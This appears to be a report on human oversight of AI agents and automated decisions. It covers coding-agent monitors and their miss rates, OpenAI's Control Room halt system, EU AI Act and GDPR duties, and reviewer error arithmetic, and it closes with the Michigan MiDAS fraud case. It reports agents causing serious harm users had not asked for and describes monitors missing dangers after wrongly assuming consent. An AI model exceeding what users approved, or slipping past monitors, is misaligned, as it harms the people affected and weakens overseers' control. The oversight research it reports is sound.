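Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that the monitor allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

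The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer protecting a company's database might do better. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is to be expected when people answer the same question dozens of times.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. But people do push back when they are asked something worth thinking about, and a plan lets them see how the steps fit together.

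### Monitors that call a person

An automatic monitor has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Claude Code's monitor, as Anthropic first described it, worked in two stages. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that agents attempted in real work. A slower model then reconsidered whatever the filter flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over the benefits agent's 4,000 actions, the second stage would reduce false alarms from 340 to 16.

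The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software calls in the user. A benefits office should set a much lower limit for serious actions, and call in a caseworker the first time the monitor blocks a closure.

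OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the company's own research. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are therefore expected to pause even if they are uncertain or too overworked to investigate in time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

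### Halting as a measurable requirement

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which covers the company's research. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends the job's number to the control system. When the job next requests model output, the software checks whether the job may still run and refuses the request. The halt is delayed because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to make the halt instant.

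A published limit in seconds is much more useful than a promise that people "can intervene", because someone can test the limit. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acts every two seconds takes about 17 more actions in 35 seconds, and 1,800 in the hour allowed for the alert and the check. Control Room can shorten the wait because monitors can pause the riskiest jobs themselves, and people then decide whether work resumes.

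Stopping a model's output also does not recall a letter or cancel a payment order that has already reached the bank. A requirement for the benefits agent therefore has to cover the state of the work as well as the speed:

| Question | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt? | Any caseworker can stop the agent, but only the team leader can restart it | A new caseworker stops it without help |
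| How quickly does it work? | The agent takes its last action within 60 seconds | Order a halt at 60 random moments in rehearsals and time each one |
| What happens to the task? | Every file is either complete or unchanged, and a list shows which letters have gone out | Compare the files with the list after each halt |

The number of rehearsals matters because 20 successful halts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, while 60 make a rate above 5% unlikely.

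OpenAI's system also stops model output if Control Room breaks down. This is sensible for research, where a delay mostly costs money, but a benefits office would still have to make urgent payments during a stoppage. US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Requiring such a switch would achieve little without answers to the same three questions.

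### How well the law fits agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is broad enough to cover AI agents, but some of its duties fit them better than others. The duties to let people monitor a system and stop it apply directly. The duties to let people interpret an output and disregard it depend on a pause between the output and its effect, and an agent may act without one. A provider can create that pause by making the agent wait for approval before any action that staff cannot undo. Article 14 also requires oversight to match a system's autonomy, which supports stricter measures for agents with more freedom.

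The larger gap is in which agents count as high-risk. An agent that decides which benefits applications to close would probably qualify because of its use, but a coding agent that can delete a company's customer records generally would not. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because one company trains the model, another may build the agent, and the office using it decides which of its systems to connect. An office that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can become its provider under Article 25 and take on duties it may be poorly equipped to meet.

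Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, so it matters which action counts as the decision. Closing an application for lack of a reply ends a person's claim, at least for the time being, so it very likely counts. A caseworker who approved the plan for all 500 applications has not considered any of them, so that approval would hardly be meaningful involvement in closing a particular one. The office would need a person to decide each closure, or a law that authorises automated closures with suitable safeguards.

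The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers addressed highly autonomous systems in *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism dated 16 November 2026. They argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and recommend letting lower-risk applications move faster, with stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Any one of these conditions would be enough, so the recommendation would cover the coding agent that the Act's list of uses leaves out. The advisers also want the EU to enforce the existing Act fully and build up its own capacity to evaluate AI systems, but their advice does not bind the Commission.

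### Whether to stop asking permission for every action

Anthropic has largely stopped asking people to approve each action an agent takes. In August 2026 it made automatic checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. People then set the limits, let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the company's study, reports that Anthropic wants policymakers to focus on making intervention possible rather than on rigid controls.

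The evidence from coding is fairly strong. Besides the experiment, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Users had chosen their own settings, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap. Even if the two methods were equally safe, hundreds of unread requests would waste people's time and give a false impression of control.

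Supervision by exception may leave human oversight in place in name only. If the monitor raises no alarm, the supervisor does nothing, yet the organisation can still report that a person was in charge. The supervisor learns only about problems the monitor detects, and the company that built the agent often built the monitor too. An agent may close an application without anyone being able to explain why, because no person made the decision.

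This worry is much more serious for decisions about people than for code. A programmer who lets an agent run has chosen the risk, which falls mostly on their own project, while a benefits applicant bears the risk of someone else's choice. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a Claude Code user who draws a similar line. This engineer runs three or four sessions at once and checks in only when necessary, but reviews each item when the work touches other teams. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

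The benefits office should therefore stop requiring approval for routine steps such as filing documents, and use the time saved to review closures. If 100 applicants do not reply, spending six minutes on each file takes a caseworker 10 hours, less than half the time needed to glance at every action. To check the steps that nobody approves, the office should also review a random sample of finished, unflagged files. If the agent has mishandled one file in ten, a sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one mishandled file.

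## Testing whether human oversight works

Checking a sample of finished files shows how often an AI agent or model makes errors. An organisation also needs to know how often its reviewers make errors, because people can introduce new ones when they correct a system's output.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. The review leaves 60 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones (5% of 900), for a total of 105, five more than with no review.

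Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × wrong outputs > wrongful override rate × right outputs

which is the same as

catch rate / wrongful override rate > right outputs / wrong outputs

In the example, the right-hand side is 900/100, or 9, while the reviewer's ratio is 40/5, or 8. If a better model made only 50 errors, the reviewer would need a ratio above 19. A reviewer who improved results last year may therefore worsen them once the model improves.

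The same reviewer can still help by checking fewer files. If 240 of the outputs are based on conflicting records and 60 of those are wrong, the break-even ratio for that group is 3. By checking only that group, the reviewer would catch 24 errors and add 9, reducing the total from 100 to 85. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If leaving a wrong output in place does twice as much harm as overturning a right one, the break-even ratio for the full 1,000 falls from 9 to 4.5.

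Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this task with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from noise. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well someone distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, from *response bias*, how readily they report an error when something looks suspicious. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the three reviewers in the table below have the same sensitivity and differ only in how readily they override.

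| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught (of 100) | Right outputs overturned (of 900) | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager to override | 54 | 90 | 136 |
| As in the example | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Reluctant to override | 18 | 9 | 91 |

Telling staff to be more critical of the system could make the second reviewer behave like the first, catching more errors but making the decisions worse overall. Improving sensitivity is more useful. If clearer records let the second reviewer catch 64 wrong outputs while still overturning 45 right ones, only 81 errors would remain. Gaube and colleagues list several things that make errors harder to detect, including badly designed screens, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

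### An experiment with a fair and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers protect applicants from a discriminatory system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

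The applicants were real people. In an earlier stage, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models used neither characteristic. The professionals earned more if the person they hired did more sums or the borrower repaid more. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

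Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. They also favoured Germans over Italians by a slightly smaller margin. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. In fact they paid little attention to either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report that even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust a system's advice even when it is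 better than one's own judgement. Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money:

| | Without AI | With generic AI | If they had followed it | With fair AI | If they had followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Sums by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The table probably overstates what they lost, because the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 applicants. Even so, the professionals gained almost nothing from having an AI, and those with the generic one still absorbed some of its bias. A low rate of agreement with a system therefore does not prove that reviewers resist its bias.

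The gender effects are small, and the comparison relies on a separate estimate for each group, so chance may explain part of the difference. Choosing between two strangers from six facts is also far simpler than real hiring, and the choices did not affect anyone's career. A warning about discrimination did not make people follow the generic AI less than the fair one, and this finding weakens the case for human oversight most. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings can reduce how much of an AI's bias people take on, so the effect of a warning may depend on the task and the wording.

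The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. These participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### What recruiters did at Jobindex

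A study of real recruiters in Denmark had a more encouraging result. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs handled between April 2023 and July 2025 by Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip them. The screen hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

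Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means that recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
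| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |
| – of these, chosen from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers found that the most balanced lists came from recruiters who first looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for themselves.

That conclusion is weaker than the study's size suggests, because recruiters chose for each job whether to look at the suggestions, often based on the job's difficulty and sector. If they skipped the suggestions more often when looking for electricians, most of whom are men, the ratio for skipped jobs would be lower even if the AI had no effect on recruiters. There is some sign of this in the AI's own lists. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't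 look. That difference of about 0.03 could account for most of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The paper's text also gives this gap as 0.063, but the averages it reports differ by only 0.041.

There is stronger evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's suggestions. For the same set of jobs, the ratio rose from 0.710 among the AI's top suggestions to 0.791 among the candidates recruiters chose from its list, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement. Kaya and Bogers attribute the improvement to closer attention, because the ratio also rose at each stage from candidates recruiters only saw, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted.

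Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data. The company does not know who got the jobs. A more balanced list may not be better, although candidates responded positively about as often whether or not the list was balanced.

Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the recruiters at Jobindex could read a whole CV and find people the AI had not suggested. An employer that wants results like Jobindex's should let recruiters search for candidates themselves instead of only approving or rejecting names on a list.

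### Judges and child-protection staff

Field studies of public officials show that how well human oversight works depends heavily on what reviewers know and how they use it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some scores incorrectly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

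*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking but uninformative details.

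Overrides can also introduce discrimination. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied Kentucky, where low- and moderate-risk defendants were supposed to be released without having to post money unless the judge gave a reason. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk. Such *selective overriding*, in which reviewers depart from a system more readily for some groups than for others, can lead to unequal decisions even when the model treats the groups equally.

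In each of these settings, officials could depart from the algorithm, but only some of them had useful additional information and used it well. An average across all reviewers may therefore not show that a few help a great deal while many do harm.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in making decisions, while people creating content tended to gain. Combining the two usually improved results when people were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. That fits the break-even calculation, since overriding a more accurate system is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

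This is a strict comparison, since a team can outperform people working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and those from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss. The experiments are poor evidence of how people work with current models, but the method remains useful because it compares the team with both people and AI working alone.

Recchia and colleagues ran two later experiments with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In one, 192 non-specialists answered difficult questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. They may have become more willing to disagree with the model without getting better at judging when to. In the other experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more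 confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

The researchers also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with AI had outperformed both people alone and AI alone. They found that the gain probably came partly from people knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. This is another reason to have reviewers gather new facts instead of rechecking the model's data.

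Better models may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe work by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

The direction of an error can also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if the wrong score was labelled as AI-generated. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. An organisation that tests its reviewers only with errors that favour applicants could therefore miss automation bias that hurts applicants.

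### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that the policies assume people can provide oversight that, according to the evidence, they mostly cannot. The promise of oversight then makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. An agency that could not justify letting a bad model decide alone might get the same model approved by adding a human reviewer.

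Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The most direct reply to Green's view is that people do sometimes catch a system's errors, and Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) point to cases where operators did so in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. But they also acknowledge that training and confidence scores don't consistently help, and they find it ironic that organisations often introduce AI to overcome human shortcomings and then ask the same people to supervise it. The Allegheny study supports their reply, while the bail study is closer to Green's view.

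Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that it can also make someone accountable for a decision and allow empathy for a person's circumstances. They give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and finds out about a learning disability or problems at home. An error count based on exam marks would not capture the value of that conversation. The accountability argument is weaker when reviewers have little control, because they may take blame that belongs to the system's designers.

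Institutional oversight can fail too. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt, but the proposal it saw did not mention income averaging or the legal obstacle. And officials who approve a system before launch cannot detect that one applicant's file contains another person's debt. Green is still right to put the burden of proof on agencies. Before a system affects anyone, an agency that relies on reviewers to make it safe should have evidence that they can.

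### Why the law struggles with automation bias

The AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias. They see several difficulties in applying a psychological concept as a legal rule.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice in the manual is not enough to make reviewers aware of automation bias, although providers may conclude that it is. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that the measures should actually reduce the bias. The duty explicitly covers only providers, but the workload, training and working environment that deployers control can also cause automation bias. They would therefore extend the duty to deployers through the requirement that reviewers have the necessary competence, training and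 support.

Proving that automation bias occurred is harder still. A court usually looks at one or a few decisions. If an officer approved a wrong refusal, the cause could have been automation bias, a misleading record or an ordinary misjudgement, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a single file. Psychologists detect the bias through experiments with many decisions, which would be expensive to recreate for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the logs, including timestamps that may indicate whether reviewers were paying attention.

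People may also disagree about which decision was right. Suppose a provider adopts the four-fifths rule as its standard, and its hiring system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, a ratio of 75%. By that rule, a reviewer who accepts this result has missed an error. But the employer may reasonably think that a difference of one person proves nothing, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold. Langer and colleagues stress that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well reviewers detect unfairness.

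A duty to fight automation bias could also lead to overcorrection. To show compliance, a provider might design a screen that encourages reviewers to disagree with the system, and they would then overturn more correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may be designed to tolerate some human error to keep people in control. That is a defensible choice, but some of the harm would fall on applicants whose correct approvals are overturned.

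They recommend that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep up with findings on the causes of automation bias and its remedies. They write that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be the best approach, but they expect lawmakers to consider it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. An organisation can run a simpler test at a much lower cost. This test also avoids part of the problem of proof, because the tester knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

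### A test plan

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to recommend whether to pay or refuse claims, and caseworkers review every recommendation. It could test its oversight in these steps:

1. **Prepare the files.** Select old claims on which two experienced caseworkers, working separately, agree about the right result. Plant errors in 200 of them, such as another person's income or a missing digit, so that the recommendation is wrong. Make half of the errors too harsh and half too lenient, and copy the kinds of mistakes that appeals have revealed. Keep a larger set of sound files in which the recommendation is right.
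2. **Mix them into the normal queue.** Spread the files over several weeks, so that errors are about as rare as in real work. Tell caseworkers that tests take place, but not which files belong to them. Block all letters and payments from the test files.
3. **Count both kinds of mistake.** Calculate the share of planted errors that caseworkers correct and the share of sound files that they wrongly overturn.
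4. **Have other caseworkers decide the same files without the model.** This shows whether the combination does better than either people or the model alone.
5. **Compare groups.** Put the same error into pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's name or sex, and send the two versions to different caseworkers.
6. **Act on the results.** Decide beforehand what result would lead the office to reduce workloads, change the screen, review different cases or suspend the model.

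Step 3 needs enough sound files to estimate the rate of wrongful overrides precisely. Suppose caseworkers correct 120 of the 200 planted errors (60%) and overturn 20 of 400 sound files (5%). The ratio of these rates is 12, above the break-even figure of 9 for a model that is wrong 10% of the time. But with so few wrongful overrides, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 8 to 19, so the office cannot be confident that review helps. With the same rates and 1,600 sound files, the range narrows to between about 9.4 and 15. Sound files are also easier to prepare, because nobody has to plant errors in them.

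For step 4, suppose the model alone gets 100 of 1,000 representative files wrong, caseworkers alone get 130 wrong and the two together get 85 wrong. Review is then worth having. If they get 115 wrong together, the caseworkers do better with the model than without it, but the office would make fewer errors by following the model every time. The law might still require a reviewer, or the office might want one for cases that require a conversation. The office should then try to improve the reviewers' performance, for instance by giving them more time or access to new information.

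Step 5 needs matched files because ordinary override rates also depend on how often the model is wrong in each group. If the model wrongly refuses twice as many claimants in group B as in group A, good caseworkers should reverse more refusals in group B. Matched files remove this difference. If caseworkers catch 70 of 100 errors in files with Dutch-sounding names and 50 of 100 in otherwise identical files with foreign-sounding names, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The office should also compare wrongful overrides in matched files where the model was right, because caseworkers can discriminate by overturning correct approvals.

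Tests with planted errors probably overstate somewhat the share of real errors that people catch, because invented mistakes may be easier to notice and people who know that tests are under way may concentrate harder. The tests also work best for factual errors. When a case depends on judgement, such as whether a parent's explanation is credible, two experienced caseworkers may not agree on a right answer to test against.

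The results should lead to changes in the system before they lead to discipline, or caseworkers will try to spot the test files instead of the errors. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would also address the complaint about missing feedback. Testing should also continue after launch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment and warns that oversight without it could leave people worse off.

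Many organisations instead report an *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change, because their software already records it. On its own, it reveals very little. Here are three reviewers who each override 50 of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only real errors | 50 | 0 | 50 |
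| Is right half the time | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

All three have an override rate of 5%, but one halves the number of errors, one makes no difference and one adds 40.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 8% to 4% over a year, the model may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. Planted errors can help show which. If caseworkers still catch 60% of them, the model has probably improved. If they now catch only 30%, the office should find out what has changed in their work, starting with how many files each caseworker has to review in a day.

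## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and correcting mistakes

If caseworkers catch 60% of the errors planted in a test, they probably miss at least 40% of the real ones. The person who receives a wrong decision is often the only one who can recognise the mistake, because only they know which debts and wages are theirs. To get it corrected, they need:

- notice of the decision and of the system's part in it
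- reasons they can act on
- a route to someone who can change the result
- a pause in the harm while that person reviews the case
- correction for everyone affected by the same fault, including those who never complained.

Good reasons are little use to someone whose wages the state has already taken, so an organisation has to provide all five.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

When a company makes a solely automated decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required. The EU Court of Justice answered much of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

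An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When CK asked how the bureau had reached her score, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused.

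CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held instead that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A separate part of Article 15 lets people see their data and check whether it is correct.

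The words "actually applied" matter because an explanation must account for the result the person received. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the good rating that CK was sent, the bureau must explain the difference.

The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, since a judge can compare the explanation with the real model without showing the model to competitors. But the process is slow, and CK was still trying to find out why she had been refused a €10 phone contract more than five years after winning her first case.

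### When a person takes the decision with a system's help

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* goes further than the GDPR because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies to the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, except critical infrastructure. Someone affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, provided the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

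It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. A customer could reply that the legislators chose which provisions to postpone and did not include Article 86. The customer's reading fits the list of dates better, but a court could accept either.

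Even if the customer is right, few people may find out that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell them, but that duty has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026).

### General and specific explanations

The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining solely automated decisions on 21 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A *general explanation* describes how the process works for everyone, including the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. The organisation should provide it without being asked, usually before the decision, for example on the application form.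 A *specific explanation* covers one person's case, including the data the system used, how much each factor counted, any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the result. The organisation should provide it on request.

The authority recommends starting an explanation with a short overview and offering more detail to those who want it. Citing an Amsterdam court, it advises against vague words such as "may" and "possibly". A company can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but it must have a concrete reason and tell the person that it has left something out.

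The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the authority appears not to have published a final version yet.

Requiring people to request a specific explanation is the weak point. Someone who has seen only the general explanation cannot know that their file contains an error, so they have little reason to ask. A lender's software can produce the specific explanation automatically, so the lender should include it in every refusal letter. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens itself describes a similar problem in hiring, where some employers see more detailed results from an online assessment than the candidate does. It warns that candidates can hardly defend themselves against results they have not seen.

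### Two explanations of the same refusal

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan of €12,000 because the credit bureau has added another person's credit card debt to their file. A poor letter might read:

> Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan at this time. Our automated assessment considers a range of factors, which may include your income, financial commitments and credit history. Your score did not meet our lending criteria.

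An adequate letter would read more like this:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €12,000. A computer model made this decision, and nobody at the bank has reviewed it. The main reason is how much you already owe. Our records, based on figures from Credit Bureau C, show debts of €9,200: a car loan of €3,000 from Bank A and a credit card balance of €6,200 at Bank B. If you had owed less than €5,000 and nothing else had been different, the model would have approved the loan. We also used your monthly income (€2,400) and rent (€850), which you gave us. If any of this is wrong, or there is something else we should know, you can call us or reply by 30 June. A loan officer who can approve the loan will look at your case and answer within ten working days, free of charge. We will hold the interest rate we quoted until then. If you still disagree, you can complain to the outside body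 named below.

The second letter lets the customer see the mistake at once, because they have no credit card at Bank B. Everything in the first letter is true, but it contains nothing the customer could recognise as a mistake. The second letter gives the amounts, their source and the change that would have reversed the result, and it identifies someone with the power to correct the result. It does not explain how the model works, and it is short because a list of 40 factors could hide the wrong debt as effectively as the first letter does.

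The bank can test its letters before using them. It could give 20 people an invented financial history and a refusal letter that contains one wrong fact. The letter would pass only if at least 18 of them found the mistake and explained how they would challenge it.

### Whether explanations of complex models mislead

Many models are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a result, so developers use methods such as Shapley values to estimate afterwards how much each factor contributed. Douglas (2025) objects in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that these methods only approximate the model's reasoning, so people may trust an explanation that is wrong. Douglas would restrict fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret, and would not automate predictions of how people will behave, such as whether a borrower will default.

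One reply is that people need grounds to contest a decision but don't need to know how the model works. Whether the credit card debt belongs to the customer does not depend on how the model combined it with 40 other factors. The bank can also check the most useful sentence in the letter by running the model again with debts of €4,900. If the model then approves the loan, that supports the sentence, however complex the model is.

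A true explanation can still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a bank would have approved a customer's application if she had less debt, or if she had a different postcode. If the bank's letter mentions only the debt, she will not suspect discrimination. The bank should therefore decide in advance which factors its letters must always disclose, and have an analyst check for disparities between groups.

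Douglas's objection is strongest when the customer accepts every fact but thinks the refusal is unjustified. The bank then has to defend its reasoning, which is much easier with a simple model. Douglas acknowledges that complex models tend to be more accurate. A bank should measure that gain on its own data and use the simpler model if the gain is small.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud

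In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules, which Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in his December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*.

When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to respond, and those who used paper had 14. If they did not respond, the system classified them as having committed intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The program had no way to assess intent. The questionnaire gave no facts about the accusation and did not warn that failing to respond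 would count as fraud.

MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the state demanded the overpayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

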